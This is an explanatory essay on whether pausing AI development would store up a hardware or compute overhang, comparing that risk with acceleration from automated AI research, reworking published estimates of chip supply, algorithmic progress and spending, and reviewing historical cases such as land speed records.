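# Hardware Overhang, Automated AI Research and the Case for Pausing AI

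## What a pause, a hardware overhang and automated AI research are

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to some or all of the work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable. Supporters want time to make such systems safe and time for laws and institutions to adjust. Two forecasts of sudden acceleration are relevant to a pause. One is based on hardware overhang, the computing hardware that would accumulate while AI developers waited. The other is based on AI systems taking over AI research from people. Slowing AI is a current policy issue in late 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the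 Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The inputs to AI progress

AI developers need chips, money, better software, researchers and experiments. The chips supply compute, the amount of calculation available for training models, running them and testing research ideas. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first sold mainly for video games. Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022 and was doubling every seven months. The two figures match only loosely, because a thousandfold rise over that period means a doubling about every five months.

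Money limits how much of that capacity any one developer can have. Capability rises closely enough with compute that a developer who firmly believes in scaling might want to buy a thousand times more compute at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that nobody does this because investors who are unsure of their returns will not put $10 trillion into one computing cluster. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times as much.

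Software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gets more capability from the same compute. Newman credits the large American developers' pursuit of efficiency with cutting the cost of a given level of capability about tenfold a year. Software progress depends on researchers and their experiments, and neither is easy to scale up. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, doubted in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that 10,000 people researching for one year could beat 1,000 people researching for ten. Some insights depend on earlier ones, and a researcher cannot move on until the last experiment is finished. AI experiments also need chips, and when these are scarce, extra researchers achieve little. This limit is known as the compute bottleneck.

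### Training a model and running it

A developer uses compute at two stages. Training compute goes into making a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* that the calculations within a step run in parallel, but the steps follow one another, and every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin. Tens of thousands of chips must therefore work as one machine. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A handful of chips is enough to do this for many users at once.

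So the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a very large number of copies of it. A writer under the name devrandom did the sum in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), using Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters from Meta. Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can produce about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Suppose that each copy needs 40 tokens a second, which is well above human reading speed. Then:

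- copies per chip: 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50
- copies on the training cluster: 24,000 × 50 = 1,200,000

A "copy" in this calculation is a stream of text, and 1.2 million streams from a 2024 model were far from equivalent to 1.2 million researchers. Devrandom was concerned about a future model with human-level ability for which the same ratio held.

The ratio may well grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, while the compute needed to run a copy is proportional to the parameters alone. Developers usually give a larger model more data. If they triple both, training takes nine times as much compute and running each copy takes three times as much, as a reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) pointed out. A cluster nine times larger could then run three times as many copies. However, Newman notes that a single request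 can now set an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) working for minutes or hours, so a fixed stock of chips completes fewer tasks than the number of copies suggests.

### Two meanings of "hardware overhang"

A hardware overhang, which some writers call a compute overhang, is computing hardware that AI developers could quickly put to use but are not yet using. The term covers two different situations, and much of the dispute over pauses becomes confusing when people conflate them.

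The term goes back at least to October 2010, when Sandberg used it in his account of a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), discussed a popular argument that cheap, powerful computers would bring human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg asked what would follow if hardware or software was the limiting factor.

If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little capacity left to run more copies, and further growth can be only as fast as growth in the hardware supply. If software is the limit instead, because the necessary ideas come slowly, computers will keep improving for years past the level that a human-level system needs. When somebody finds the ideas, there will be a large surplus of hardware, and the makers can immediately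 run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early arrival of human-level AI would be comparatively gradual and a late one abrupt.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider public. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his suggestion that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later defined a hardware overhang in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone has developed the software. A great many such systems would then probably exist as soon as the first one did.

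Members of the reading group raised the good objection that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers should already have been using it on earlier, weaker systems, leaving no surplus when a human-level one arrived. By 2026 developers do use about all the chips they can get. Newman reports a shortage so severe that rental prices for four-year-old H100s have risen. An overhang in the older sense is still possible, however, because Sandberg's reasoning left out the gap between training and running a model. He assumed that a project at the limit of its hardware would have little left to run copies. With present methods, a developer can use every chip it has to train a model and then use the same chips to run it. The web page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,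 makes this point briefly. The developer would have to take some of those chips away from paying customers or from the next training run, but it would not have to wait for new ones to be made.

The later meaning concerns training and policy. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang by how far leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, above all by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. He proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the law limited training runs to a certain size and a developer had the chips, money and skill to carry out one a hundred times larger next month, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude. This kind of overhang arises when something, most obviously a pause, holds developers below what they could otherwise do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appealed to a hardware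 overhang in 2023 when he argued for moving quickly.

The term has never had a settled meaning. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Stein-Perlman says that when he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer matched neither definition. They took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this meaning was useless because how much hardware is enough depends entirely on how good the algorithms are, and he advised people to define the term or avoid it. AI Impacts said in a reply to a reader that the sense in which running a model is cheap seemed to have become less common. Newman uses “overhang” more broadly, to include chip factories, digital text and office work that existed before AI could make use of them.

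The two main senses of overhang therefore require different evidence. An overhang of hardware for running copies can exist without a pause, and its size depends on how much less compute it takes to run a model than to train it. An overhang of unused training compute depends on how long a restriction lasts, how the supply of chips changes in the meantime, and whether developers can immediately make good use of a much larger training run. A pause might enlarge both, since a bigger stock of chips could train a bigger model and then run more copies of it.

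### Kinds of pause

How much hardware builds up during a pause depends on what the pause stops. The mildest of the usual proposals caps the compute developers may use to train any one model. They may still look for better algorithms, train smaller models and sell the models they have. Revenue from those sales continues to pay for chips, so chip makers keep producing them. Stein-Perlman called such a cap the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang. He noted that some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, clearly do not create one.

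A halt to all capabilities research would stop the search for better algorithms as well as training, so only hardware would keep improving. It is doubtful that hardware would improve at its usual rate. *Takeoff*, a chapter of CeSIA's textbook on AI safety, mentions the argument that chip companies would make fewer chips if data centres stopped buying them, but adds that data centres might stockpile chips during a short pause and that engineers could improve chip designs without manufacturing many.

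The strictest version of a pause also stops the production of AI chips, so the stock of chips doesn't grow during the pause and little new training compute can build up. In 2010, Sandberg raised the similar idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), and immediately asked who would want to do it.

Pacing, unlike all of these, means slowing progress to a chosen speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe.

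### Automated AI research, takeoff and speed multipliers

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do the work that human researchers and engineers do now. The automation can be partial or full. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI companies using their systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and then considers systems that could handle the whole cycle, from choosing the research question and designing the experiment to testing and refining the result. With full automation, according to a widespread view that Magnus Vinding summarises in *When Machines Improve Machines*, machines take over the design of smarter machines and human slowness no longer holds back development. The resulting increase in pace is the human-out-of-the-loop speed-up. If better AI software does better AI research,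 which produces still better software, progress may keep accelerating on existing hardware. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long it would last and also about what to call the possibilities. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. CeSIA's textbook counts months or years as slow. He also offered a simple formula, which the reading-group guide reproduces:

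rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is too loose for prediction, but it shows how the two forecasts of acceleration differ. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance until it is all in use, because developers can get a better system just by using more chips. Automated research raises optimisation power. After what Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next.

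A speed multiplier states how many times faster AI progress runs than at some earlier rate. With a multiplier of 10, a year's progress at the old rate takes about five weeks. The same measure can be applied to technology as a whole. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, the multiplier would be 20. A multiplier means little without its baseline. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, a forecast of "ten times faster" implies considerably faster progress when the baseline is late 2026 than when it is 2024.

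### The two claims

People who object to a pause because of hardware argue that chips would keep improving and accumulating while developers waited. Once the pause ended, developers could train much larger models almost immediately. This would start a period of catch-up growth, in which AI advanced faster than normal towards the level it would have reached without the pause. Society would then have less time to adjust to each new capability than if there had been no pause.

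The rival claim is that a far larger speed-up will come when AI systems take over AI research and the work no longer depends on people. On this view, the speed-up will come when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not there has been a pause before then.

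## The argument that a pause stores up fast progress

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the hardware argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that OpenAI published in February 2023. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He described four possible futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was safest. He wrote that AI developers might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

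Altman does not mention a pause in that sentence, and he did not oppose every kind of slowing. In the same essay he wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. His claim about overhang was that the later AGI arrives, the more hardware will be available to speed up whatever comes next. Sandberg had concluded much the same in 2010.

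In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) applied the idea to regulation. They set out to give the strongest version of OpenAI's case, though neither worked there or fully accepted the argument. They conceded that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be even better, since society would have more time beforehand and no less afterwards. But they argued that a late AGI makes a slow takeoff less likely, because a new computing technology or a sudden inflow of capital could cause a jump in the supply of compute, and a moratorium on large training runs would add to the overhang directly.

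Applied to a pause, the argument has three premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving and accumulating during the pause.
2. Developers can put the extra hardware to good use soon after the pause.
3. The pause ends suddenly.

If all of these hold, AI will advance faster after the pause than it would have without one, but that alone does not make a pause harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less useful from the much stronger claim that it makes a pause worse than nothing. The stronger claim is true only if progress rebounds so quickly that safety researchers have less time to work on highly capable models than they would have had without a pause.

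### Catching up or carrying on

In the AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a developer stops doing larger training runs for a while and then starts again. In one, the developer returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so the pause delays all later progress by its own length.

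Whether developers catch up fully after a pause or merely resume progress makes a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend would otherwise have continued, a pause from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030 would prevent the largest training run from growing by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. With full catch-up, developers carry out a run of that size in 2030, almost as if there had been no pause. If progress merely resumes at its earlier rate, they reach that size in 2033.

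Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models but said he did not know where. He suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute would have been. The smaller the gap, the more compute matters relative to the research done in the intervening years, and compute is what a pause can store up. He also asked whether a developer could immediately do a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) without wasting most of the compute. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

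He doubted, for several reasons, that progress would fully catch up after a pause. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had learned from one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, generate useful data and help with research. A pause interrupts all of these, and a larger stock of chips cannot replace them.

One reader who replied to Hadshar and Lintz roughly estimated that half of the progress lost during a pause would come back quickly. The estimate assumes that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress, and that only hardware keeps improving during the pause. A six-month pause would then shorten the later, more capable period by three months. The equal weighting was a guess, and it does not match the current figures well.

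### How a pause might end

Stein-Perlman pointed out that an overhang has no effect as long as nobody can evade a cap on training compute and nobody lifts it. He therefore wanted to know how such a cap would fail or end.

How easily developers can evade a cap depends partly on the size of the training runs it forbids. Inspectors will find it far easier to detect every run above 10²⁶ FLOP than every run above 10²⁰, and any fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as the world's stock of chips grows. Where the cap applies also matters, because a cap in the United States alone might push developers abroad or leave them behind foreign rivals who aren't subject to it.

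A cap could end suddenly in several ways. It might expire without the government renewing it, or someone might meet a condition set for ending it. A court might find it unlawful. A government might repeal it because opinion has shifted, or because a rival country has demonstrated something alarming, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. Stein-Perlman judged a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advised anyone designing a cap to plan for what comes after it. The cap could rise gradually, or safety audits of each large training run could replace it.

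Policy can do most about this premise. Suppose developers have enough hardware for a training run 16 times larger than the ceiling allows. A ceiling that doubled every three months would release that reserve over a year. Progress would still be fast, but officials would set the pace and could stop at any step. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that ends all at once on a fixed date than against one that raises the ceiling in steps.

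### The calculation that gave 32,000

A commenter called Logan, replying to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, multiplied three factors to estimate how much progress a three-year pause would store up.

Logan based his hardware estimate on Nvidia's graphics cards. The 4090 was four times better at running AI models than its predecessor, the 3090. He assumed that three more generations would appear during the pause, each with the same gain, so a dollar would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. He also assumed a 64-fold improvement in algorithms, arguing that they had historically improved faster than hardware and that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs. Spending on the largest runs had been tripling every year, but he assumed that the amount developers were willing to spend would only double each year, giving a factor of 8.

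- hardware and algorithms: 64 × 64 = 4,096
- with spending: 4,096 × 8 = 32,768

Logan concluded that this was a large discontinuous change by anybody's standards. The calculation is worth redoing because there are now measurements for each factor, and they differ considerably from his figures.

His figure for hardware was far too high. The 4090 came out two years after the 3090, and a fourfold gain every two years compounds to a factor of 8 over three years. Buyers of AI chips have gained less than that. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That compounds to a factor of 3.3 over three years, with an interval of 2.5 to 4.6. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than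 its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year.

These gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A one-year pause could therefore coincide with almost no improvement or with a doubling. Epoch's measure also uses the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which can differ substantially from speeds on real workloads.

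For algorithms, Logan's 64 was probably too low. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold over three years. Its 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, or from 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts algorithmic efficiency gains at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60-fold estimate by tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level.

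Growth in spending is harder to estimate because it depends on whose spending one counts. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, which would be 43-fold over three years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But these companies have grown partly by taking over a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which pays for much of the industry's hardware, has grown by about 70% a year, or 4.9-fold over three years. Even this pace may be hard to keep up, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

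| Growth over three years | Logan's figure | With Epoch AI's central figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms and data | 64 | 1,000 |
| Spending | 8 | 4.9 |
| Product | 32,768 | about 16,000 |

The two totals are within a factor of two of each other, but only by coincidence. Logan's total came equally from hardware and algorithms, while the new total comes almost entirely from algorithms, which nobody can measure well. Epoch's interval for the algorithmic factor alone means the total could be anywhere from 130 to 2 million.

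### What a cap stores up and what a full halt stores up

Three years without a pause would produce the same 16,000. A pause differs only in holding back some of that growth and then releasing it all at once, so the size of the jump depends on which factors it holds back.

Under a cap on training compute, researchers who find a method that is ten times more efficient can use it at once to train a better model within the cap. AI therefore keeps advancing, though more slowly, and lifting the cap adds only the extra chips and money. With the figures above, that is a jump of 3.3 × 4.9, or about 16 times. Logan's multiplication fits a policy that lets researchers keep inventing better methods but bars anyone from using them to build a more capable model. A limit on capability instead of compute might work like that.

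It is uncertain how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Most of the later refinements they tested gave the same modest benefit at every scale. On small models, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. By extrapolation, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (measured in orders of magnitude) to two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the Transformer itself and a better balance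 between model size and training data.

If they are right, much of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from the growth of compute, which increases the savings from a few old ideas. A cap on compute would stop that part of the progress, and multiplying a factor for algorithms by a factor for compute counts some of the same gain twice. However, Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation runs five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which did not cover improvements in data. Epoch also observes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. Software progress therefore continued under conditions similar to a cap.

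A full halt to capabilities research removes the factor for algorithms, leaving only growth in the stock of chips, which depends on how many chips people keep buying. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. Chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million of them were new. Epoch AI finds that sales have grown 2.5-fold each year since 2024. If they grew at the same rate in 2026, they would come to about 33 million, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of that year. The table shows how much that stock would grow over the next three years under various assumptions, ignoring the old chips that wear out.

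| Chip supply during a three-year pause | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 16 times |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level and chips keep improving by 49% a year | 5 times |
| Spending falls to half its 2026 level and chips keep improving | 3 times |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level and chips stop improving | 3 times |
| Production stops | no growth |

The 16 in the top row matches the 16 calculated above from prices and spending, but the two figures are not independent, because Epoch used the same sales data for its prices. The top row applies to a cap that leaves the AI business otherwise intact, and one of the next three rows probably applies to a full halt.

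Training compute already grows fivefold a year, so a 16-fold jump is worth about 20 months of growth and a fivefold jump is worth a year. The jumps are worth less time when software progress is counted too. Epoch multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency from software and calls the result effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold. A 16-fold jump is then worth eight or nine months of ordinary progress, and a fivefold jump about five months. After a three-year halt, developers would still be about two and a half years behind where they would have been. The jump in hardware would therefore recover less than half of the lost time, unless software progress is a good deal slower than Epoch's best guess.

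Some reserve exists even without a pause. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 30% of that in practice. If the owner gave the whole site to one training run for two months, or 5.2 million seconds, the run would come to:

1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5,200,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

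This is nearly five times the size of Grok 4, although other companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. If the biggest site grew 16-fold along with the rest of the stock, a cap set today at the level of Grok 4 could be followed in three years by a run about 75 times larger, compared with 125 times larger under the old trend. Developers could therefore come fairly close to catching up in compute after a cap. Stein-Perlman could not say whether a developer with no experience of the sizes in between could make good use of such a leap.

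### Would chip makers keep building?

The calculation for a cap assumes that chip sales keep growing as before, but *Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes this. AI companies barred from larger training runs have less reason to buy chips, hire researchers or build data centres. Chip makers who expect lower sales invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people enter the field. All the inputs to progress would therefore grow more slowly. Many of the steps must also happen in sequence, so working through an overhang might take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause. In the essay's view, the chip shortage of 2023 was strong evidence against a sudden jump, because manufacturers that had expanded too cautiously during a boom would surely be more cautious after losing their most eager customers.

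Logan replied that training by a few leading companies accounts for only part of the demand for chips. Nvidia had grown by selling chips for video games, and people would want more and more chips to run existing AI models. He blamed the shortage on physical limits to the speed of construction and on Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist makes more profit by producing less. Another commenter doubted that a pause would deter anyone from entering the field unless it had already lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue. A third thought that pausing only the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The essay's author asked in reply whether companies would really keep raising their spending along a smooth curve if the pause lasted ten years.

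Logan's reply is more convincing in 2026 than it was when he wrote it. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute, including Google's and Meta's AI divisions, together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, social media recommendation systems, and other uses that a cap on the largest training runs would hardly affect. The leading developers also earn a great deal from existing models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for coding and agents.

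The supply of compute has not kept up with demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still not have enough compute. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. If developers stopped buying chips for large training runs, other customers with unfilled orders would take them. A shortage therefore supports the overhang argument, at least for a cap, and the essay drew the wrong lesson from it.

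The objection still partly holds for a long or strict pause. Some of the demand for AI is for the newest model, and it might level off if no newer one came out. Cloud companies that spend more than their operations bring in need lenders and shareholders who expect growth, and a government that announced a ten-year halt would immediately weaken that expectation. A halt would probably move chip supply from the top row of the table towards the middle rows. Even in those rows, the stock of chips at least triples in three years, because chip makers already produce so much each year relative to the existing stock.

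If demand from users keeps chip factories busy during a pause, it also makes the chips expensive to divert to a giant training run afterwards. The chips would already be serving users, so a developer would have to turn away its own customers or outbid another company's. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Lead times and shortages

Developers need time to build a large cluster, even when they have the money. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates how long it takes to go from planning an AI project to deploying the model at each scale of investment. Epoch AI expects lead times to grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

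| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
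| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

There are exceptions, such as the first Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days. But Epoch calculated that the accumulated delays would push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030, the date the trend then implied, to about 2035.

Lead times weaken the overhang argument if companies stop ordering new clusters during the pause, because developers who want a much larger one afterwards must then wait two years or more for it, and progress resumes gradually. If companies keep ordering, the wait happens during the pause and the buildings are ready when it ends. A pause of a year or two would have little effect on deliveries, because most of what was due to arrive in that time would come from orders placed before the pause began. Customers might cancel, but they would lose a lot of money on half-finished sites. The falling-demand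 objection therefore applies mainly to longer pauses. Chips would accumulate more reliably during a short pause, but there would be less time for them to do so.

Location matters as well, because the world's stock of chips is scattered among many owners and sites. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the total stock has grown. At that pace the largest site would grow 35-fold in three years, but growth may slow. The next site on Epoch's list, Meta's Hyperion, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would make it about two and a half times the size of Colossus 2 more than a year later.

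Electricity is another limit. The largest AI data centres now need nearly a gigawatt each, and Epoch AI notes that large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Waiting for power may hold the growth in usable chips over the next three years below 16-fold. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in chip sales is already slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between chip generations. Shortages of power or chips would make the jump after a pause smaller, but they would slow progress just as much without a pause, lowering the level to which developers would be catching up. A pause would also give utilities and chip makers time to meet demand, so some of these limits might be looser at its end than at its start.

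### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused him of contradicting himself, since somebody who worries that a large supply of compute makes takeoff faster and more dangerous should not be trying to enlarge that supply. Lovely did not expect Altman to get the money, but pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the chip plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy.

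Those who defended Altman in the replies mostly explained his motives. One thought he considered faster AI progress good, which is a natural view for someone who gives great weight to what AI could do for people alive today. Such a person could care about safety and still want less caution than Altman's critics did. Another suggested that Altman saw a lead for OpenAI as a form of safety, because a company well ahead of its rivals has more control at the decisive moments, and that having its own chips would help OpenAI stay ahead. A third commenter objected that the plan seemed to involve building many more factories around the world, which would spread chips more widely and make them harder to contain.

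None of this makes the two positions consistent. A better defence is that if developers use every new chip as it arrives, a larger supply makes progress faster but does not produce a jump. This answers the charge of inconsistency for training, but not for the older kind of overhang, because more chips can still run more copies of the first human-level system, even if they were all in use the day before. Altman's reference to takeoff suggests that this older kind was at least part of what he had in mind in 2023.

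Investors and chip makers reacted to the $7 trillion figure with disbelief, but OpenAI kept expanding. According to Epoch AI, the data centres it uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecasts for 2027 exceed 10 gigawatts. Altman's conduct is a reason to doubt how much the overhang argument ever guided OpenAI's decisions, but it has no bearing on whether chips would pile up during a pause.

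## Whether paused technologies caught up afterwards

Wars, laws and market crashes have delayed other technologies while the things those technologies depended on kept improving. If progress usually rebounded afterwards, history would support the hardware overhang argument. Jeffrey Heninger searched for such rebounds in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), and his summary answer was "No."

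### The search

Heninger looked for cases that met three conditions. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had to cause the pause. An important input, such as engines for cars or GPUs for AI, had to keep improving during the pause. The improved input then had to make progress faster than usual until the technology returned to its old trend. He kept the definitions loose to avoid missing cases, so even a country's general industrial capacity could count as an input.

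He used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, most of which track only record performance. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a steep climb back to the trend, and looked into the cause wherever he saw that pattern. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

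### Land speed records

The nearest match was the land speed record. John Cobb drove at nearly 370 miles per hour in August 1939. Nobody went faster until Cobb reached 394 in 1947, and that record stood for 16 years. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove set the first jet-powered record, at 407 miles per hour, and by November 1965 he had reached 601. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the record's rise at 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car took it in 1964, and at 164 a year from then until the end of 1965.

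Heninger's explanation fits the overhang argument well. The Second World War drew industry away from racing, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Once racers had them, they made up much of the lost progress.

By November 1965, jet cars had closed a little over half the gap between the land speed record and its prewar trend. Between 1922 and 1939 the record had risen by about 14 miles per hour a year. At that pace it would have reached roughly 700 by August 1963, when the jets arrived, and 730 by November 1965. The actual record was about 290 short on the first date and 130 short on the second. Over the next 18 years, drivers added only another 33 miles per hour.

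It is unclear how far this case applies to AI. The stall outlasted the war by 18 years, and the rules of the sport may have prolonged it. The international car-racing federation at first refused to recognise Breedlove's record, partly because his engine did not drive the wheels. Heninger points out that speed records have little economic or military value and that even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He suggests that in a more important field, someone would have tried a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother. That is plausible where people are free to try, but a legal ban on larger training runs would stop developers from using new chips early, however valuable the results might be. After the ban, developers would also have far more money than racing teams to exploit those chips.

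### Fibre optics and particle accelerators

The graph for optical fibre looks the most like an overhang. Engineers measure a fibre link by multiplying its data rate by the distance a signal can travel before equipment has to regenerate it. From 1975 to 2000 this figure roughly doubled every year, with a lull before the fourth generation of the technology and a rapid recovery after it. Most new generations needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once: amplifying the light inside the fibre, correcting the spreading of the pulses, and sending many wavelengths down the same fibre. It therefore came late and brought a larger gain. From about 1992 the capacity of these systems doubled roughly every eight months.

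Particle accelerator performance followed a similar pattern, with three S-shaped curves from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each design gave diminishing returns until physicists came up with a new one. Even so, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, in particle energy or in two related measures.

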